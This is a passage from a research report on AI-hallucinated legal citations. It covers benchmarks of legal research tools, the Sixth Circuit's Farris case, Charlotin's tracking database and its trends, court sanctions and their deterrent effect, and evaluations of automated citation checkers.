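*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a new test of the two market leaders, but it covers only their tools for statutory surveys, which compare the laws of many states on one subject. On questions about state unemployment insurance, Westlaw's tool was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%, both worse than a standard RAG system. Some errors came from misreading exceptions in a statute and others from failing to find the relevant provision. These accuracy figures cannot be converted into hallucination rates. Surveys may also be especially hard, since every participant in the Vals test struggled with the one question that covered all 50 states.

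General-purpose RAG tools have similar trouble with legal material. In a trial described in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which had a small set of relevant briefs to draw on. Two-thirds of the answers had problems, including missing legal nuance as well as false citations.

A randomized trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), had a better result. It assigned law students to do legal tasks with Vincent AI, which uses RAG; with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model without RAG that reasons at length before answering; or with no AI. LLRX reports that there were 127 students and that work done with Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. The o1-preview group's work had 11, according to *Ready for Primetime*, a page by vLex, which sells Vincent AI. The trial measured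 hallucinations in the work students handed in, after they had a chance to correct the software's mistakes. The result is therefore better evidence of the risk to a finished document than of how often the tool errs.

### A specialist tool in court

A lawyer can also miss a tool's errors while editing, as happened in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with 40 years of experience, was appealing a client's sentence for drug offenses. His staff uploaded case documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours, then filed it as "CoCounsel Skill Results", a file name that made the judges suspicious.

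Every authority in question was real, but three quotations were fabricated. The brief also misstated two earlier decisions of the same court. It said that in *United States v. Washington* the court had reversed a longer sentence based on the defendant's leadership role, when the court had upheld it. It also said there was no evidence in *United States v. Anthony* that the defendant had supervised anyone, when he had admitted doing so. Howe accepted that AI had produced the quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

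Howe gave the account of how the errors arose, and the court did not examine the software. But one would expect these errors from a tool that finds real cases and misreports them, and a working link to each case would not have exposed them. The judges cited Magesh and colleagues in warning that tools from trusted legal companies need checking too. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that their Stanford study tested older products than the one Howe used. Howe's office acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, more than a year after the study's tests. *Farris* is therefore evidence that the problem outlasted those products, though a single case cannot show how common it is.

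## How many fabricated citations reach courts, and do sanctions and checking stop them?

Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material had 2,334 entries in late November 2026. The number of new decisions per quarter seems to have fallen during the year, though late additions could shrink or erase the drop. Nobody knows how many fabricated citations go unnoticed, and there is little good evidence on how much sanctions deter them. The best software reliably catches invented cases, but it also raises many false alarms.

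### What the database counts

Charlotin started the list in April 2025, when he found little data on how often hallucinations reached courts. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). To qualify, a decision must discuss AI use in more than a passing remark, and the judge must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough. But Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use, and calls this "a judgment call on my part."

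A few entries include findings that the court did not make. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, from January 2026, the judge warned the plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin notes that PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed, found at least two.

A fabricated citation enters the database only if a model invents it, the person filing it fails to check it, an opponent or judge notices, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the ruling. The total is therefore incomplete, and a change at any of these steps changes it. It can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings are prepared with AI. The legal data company Vaquill, which analyzed the database's downloadable file in October 2026, also cautions against counting every entry as a sanction, since many record only a warning.

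Coverage also varies by country. The United States had 1,492 of the 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, partly because its court records are easier to search. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that his separate list for the United Kingdom reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases on 28 October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The Bureau's count covers a smaller area and a shorter period than Lee's but a wider range of problems, including a police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement meant to make the judge weep.

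### Is the number still rising?

The database had 149 entries on 9 June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 29 December it had 712 decisions, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The table adds three totals from 2026 and the pace they imply.

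| Date | Total | Additions per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The pace of additions nearly doubled from 2025 to early 2026, held roughly steady until October and then slowed. This pace reflects when Charlotin added the decisions, which can be long after judges wrote them. Robert also reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. These figures seem to go by decision date, because they add up to 1,390, while the database grew by about 1,620 entries after 29 December. The other 230 or so would then be decisions from 2025 or earlier that Charlotin found late.

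If so, he has probably not yet found many decisions from the second half of 2026. The third quarter has only 86 fewer decisions than the first, and the count of decisions from before 2026 has grown by a third since the end of December. The fourth quarter fell much further, from about five decisions a day at the start of the year to about two, but it also has the most decisions still to find.

Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. That would be consistent with the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier. GPT-5.1 did worse than an older model in that experiment, but it included nothing released in 2026. Judges may also have stopped discussing a familiar problem at length, and the database excludes decisions that mention it only in passing. Even with the decline, there are already more decisions from 2026 than from 2025, which has at most about 870.

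Opinions differ on the scale of the problem. In December 2025 Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Bloomberg Government that it was "metastasizing in size". Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Both could be right, since Pfefferkorn was describing the problem's growth and Charlotin was describing the number of cases.

### When nobody admits to using AI

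Judges often infer from the errors that AI was involved. Charlotin listed the AI tool as "Implied" for 44 of the 50 newest decisions in the database in late January 2026. The inference is usually reasonable, since few people would invent a case and its citation by hand. It has happened, though. Liu and colleagues cite a 2009 federal court order that discusses a made-up citation.

*State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, is harder to classify. According to the Nebraska Judicial Branch's summary, a public defender's office cited two nonexistent cases in its brief appealing a murder conviction. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted checking too little and could not explain where the citations came from. She denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court struck the citations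 and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide where the citations came from, because lawyers must check their citations whether or not they use AI.

The company Axis Intelligence listed *Smith* among 48 incidents in its tracker and gave generative AI as the system involved, although its published rules exclude rulings that don't establish where a false citation came from. Applying those rules strictly would exclude *Smith*, but it would also exclude some real AI errors when lawyers didn't disclose the source.

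A lawyer's denial of using AI is weak evidence. Months earlier, in the divorce appeal *Prososki v. Regan*, a justice of the same court, the Nebraska Supreme Court, asked the husband's lawyer, Greg Lake, whether he had used AI. Lake said no, then admitted days later that he had, according to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*. The court suspended him indefinitely while disciplinary proceedings continued.

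People can also pick up a fake citation without opening a chatbot. A senior English prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in 2026, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) says the Guardian understands that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A lawyer in that position could honestly say she had not used AI to write anything. The denial in *Smith* could be true for the same reason even if the citations came from AI, but there is no evidence that this happened.

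### Who files the fabricated citations?

Vaquill counts 885 American entries involving self-represented litigants (59% of the 1,492 total) and 587 involving lawyers (39%). About 20 entries involve neither, and some concern experts, judges or prosecutors. In Britain, too, most of the people involved in 2026 were representing themselves, often in employment tribunals.

These shares do not show that a self-represented litigant who uses AI is more likely to file a fake citation than a lawyer who does. That would require knowing how many people in each group use AI. Fake citations from self-represented litigants may also be caught more often, because the opposing side often has a lawyer who can search Westlaw and quickly find that a case does not exist.

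American entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by early October. Contract disputes are the most common kind of case, followed by injury claims and civil rights cases. The database doesn't record the size of the lawyer's firm, so these counts can't show whether the problem is worse in small practices.

The entries also give little information about which tools cause the errors, since only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries name one. About half of those 117 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. ChatGPT may lead simply because so many people use it.

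### What courts do about them

Courts usually respond mildly. Of the 50 January decisions, 21 ended in a warning, only five brought a fine or an order to pay costs, and nine list no outcome. In four, the judge was still waiting for an explanation. Judges warned 16 of the 28 self-represented litigants but only five of the 21 lawyers, who more often faced a specific order or a referral to their professional body.

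Of all the American entries involving lawyers, 158 include a dollar amount, and the median is $3,000. The largest is $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case. These amounts include orders to pay an opponent's legal fees, so a large amount can reflect how much work the fake citations caused as well as how badly the lawyer behaved.

As in *Mata*, what lawyers do after someone spots the error matters a great deal. In *Couvrette*, the judge considered it a coverup to delete the fake cases but keep the legal claims they supported. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing there for six months. It also wrote that an early admission and apology might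 have reduced the penalty.

Professional discipline can go much further. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, who had been dishonest about four hallucinated cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. But Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) also describes neglected clients, other false statements and more than $647,000 in judgments against her. Her suspension is therefore a poor guide to how severely an otherwise careful lawyer would be disciplined for four fake citations.

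Fabricated citations can also harm clients. In *Prososki*, the Nebraska court struck Lake's brief and dismissed his client's appeal. The Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition in June 2026, in one of its first two rulings on AI fabrications, according to Buckley's (2026) *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*.

Judges on the same court can disagree about whether to sanction similar errors. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority declined to sanction a creditor's lawyer for false citations and quotations. Judge Hamilton dissented, arguing for penalties like those the court had recently imposed in other AI cases.

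### Do sanctions deter anyone?

Some judges think light penalties have failed. Liu and colleagues quote a 2025 Indiana ruling that imposed a heavier penalty because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." The rise in entries for American lawyers from 14 to 207 in a single year, long after *Mata* made the news, seems to support this view.

But judges see only the people who were not deterred. A lawyer who read about *Mata* and then checked every citation does not appear in any ruling. The growth in cases also depends on how many people use AI. If AI-assisted filings quadruple and the share with a fake citation falls by half, the number of filings with fakes still doubles. Sanctions could have prevented many fabricated citations in 2025 even as the total rose.

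The same problem makes it hard to credit sanctions for the apparent decline in 2026. Penalties grew while models were also changing, and Charlotin attributes the decline to the change in models.

Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants gives a little more evidence. Lawyers have more to lose from a sanction, which can damage their careers, so if sanctions deter them, their share of cases should fall. Liu and colleagues report that the self-represented share has risen every year, but this could also be because more members of the public are using chatbots or because lawyers have better databases for checking citations. A stronger test would compare courts that adopted tougher penalties or AI disclosure rules at different times, but there seems to be no published study of this kind.

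Sanctions are least likely to work on people who don't know that chatbots invent cases, and courts have found that many self-represented litigants don't know this. Liu and colleagues worry that heavy penalties could also drive these litigants away from AI altogether, including those it would have helped, while lawyers keep using it with better checking tools. They recommend clearer warnings in courts' existing guides for people without lawyers, free access to case law, and automated checking.

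### How well can software check citations?

The test by Liu and colleagues consists of 1,300 passages. A thousand come from old briefs, half of them with an error the researchers inserted, and the other 300 are mostly false statements of holdings that models wrote for the study by Dahl and colleagues. The researchers held back 390 passages for scoring. Recall is the share of the errors that the software finds. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

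F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of its flags were correct (its precision), for an F1 score of 55.0%. Without the tools, its recall was only 58.2%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, had the best F1 score, 68.8%. Its precision was much higher, at 76.1%, but it missed more than a third of the errors.

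Which is better depends on who is checking. A lawyer reviewing a draft loses a few minutes to a false alarm but could be sanctioned for a missed fake, so GPT-5's high recall is very useful. A court screening other people's filings needs higher precision, because a false alarm could cast suspicion on an honest party.

False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in real briefs than in the test, where about a quarter of the citations were false. If only 6.57% were false, as in the documents GPT-5.1 drafted, and GPT-5 flagged good citations as often as it did in the test, there would be six or seven false alarms for every real error. This is a rough estimate, since some flags concern a quotation or a holding rather than a whole citation. The ratio would be worse in briefs by careful lawyers, which would have fewer false citations.

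Long briefs are another difficulty. GPT-5 could take up to 30 steps, such as running a search or reading an opinion, on each passage. It reached that limit on 29.5% of passages, even though half of all passages had no more than two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations.

### The paywall problem

Many mistakes came from missing data. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in the free database CourtListener did not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere and flagged 25%. A fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved lacked usable text or page numbers, which helps explain why GPT-5 missed nearly half of the wrong pincites (citations to specific pages).

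American court opinions are in the public domain, but there is no complete free collection of them. The federal courts' records system charges by the page, and commercial services charge up to $100 for a search. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one tribunal there said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

When models are given the right opinion, they do much better at judging whether it supports a claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and asked them to label 3,396 short claims as supported, contradicted or not addressed. The claims resemble the notes that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". The strongest models were up to 97% accurate. They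 were worse at recognizing that a decision never addressed a point than that it contradicted one. Accuracy dropped most when a claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cited.

The high scores may partly reflect how the researchers made the test. A model wrote true claims and then altered them in set ways, such as changing "affirmed" to "reversed", so each claim had a clear right answer. Real citations often support a claim only in part. *GANDR* (2026) describes an AI tool that labels claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported or citing the wrong source. Its labels matched those of two people with legal training only 45.8% of the time. The sample deliberately included as many of the rarer labels as the common ones, which probably lowered the score. The tool and the people also often agreed that something was wrong but chose different labels. But the two people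 apparently agreed with each other on 131 of the 148 claims.
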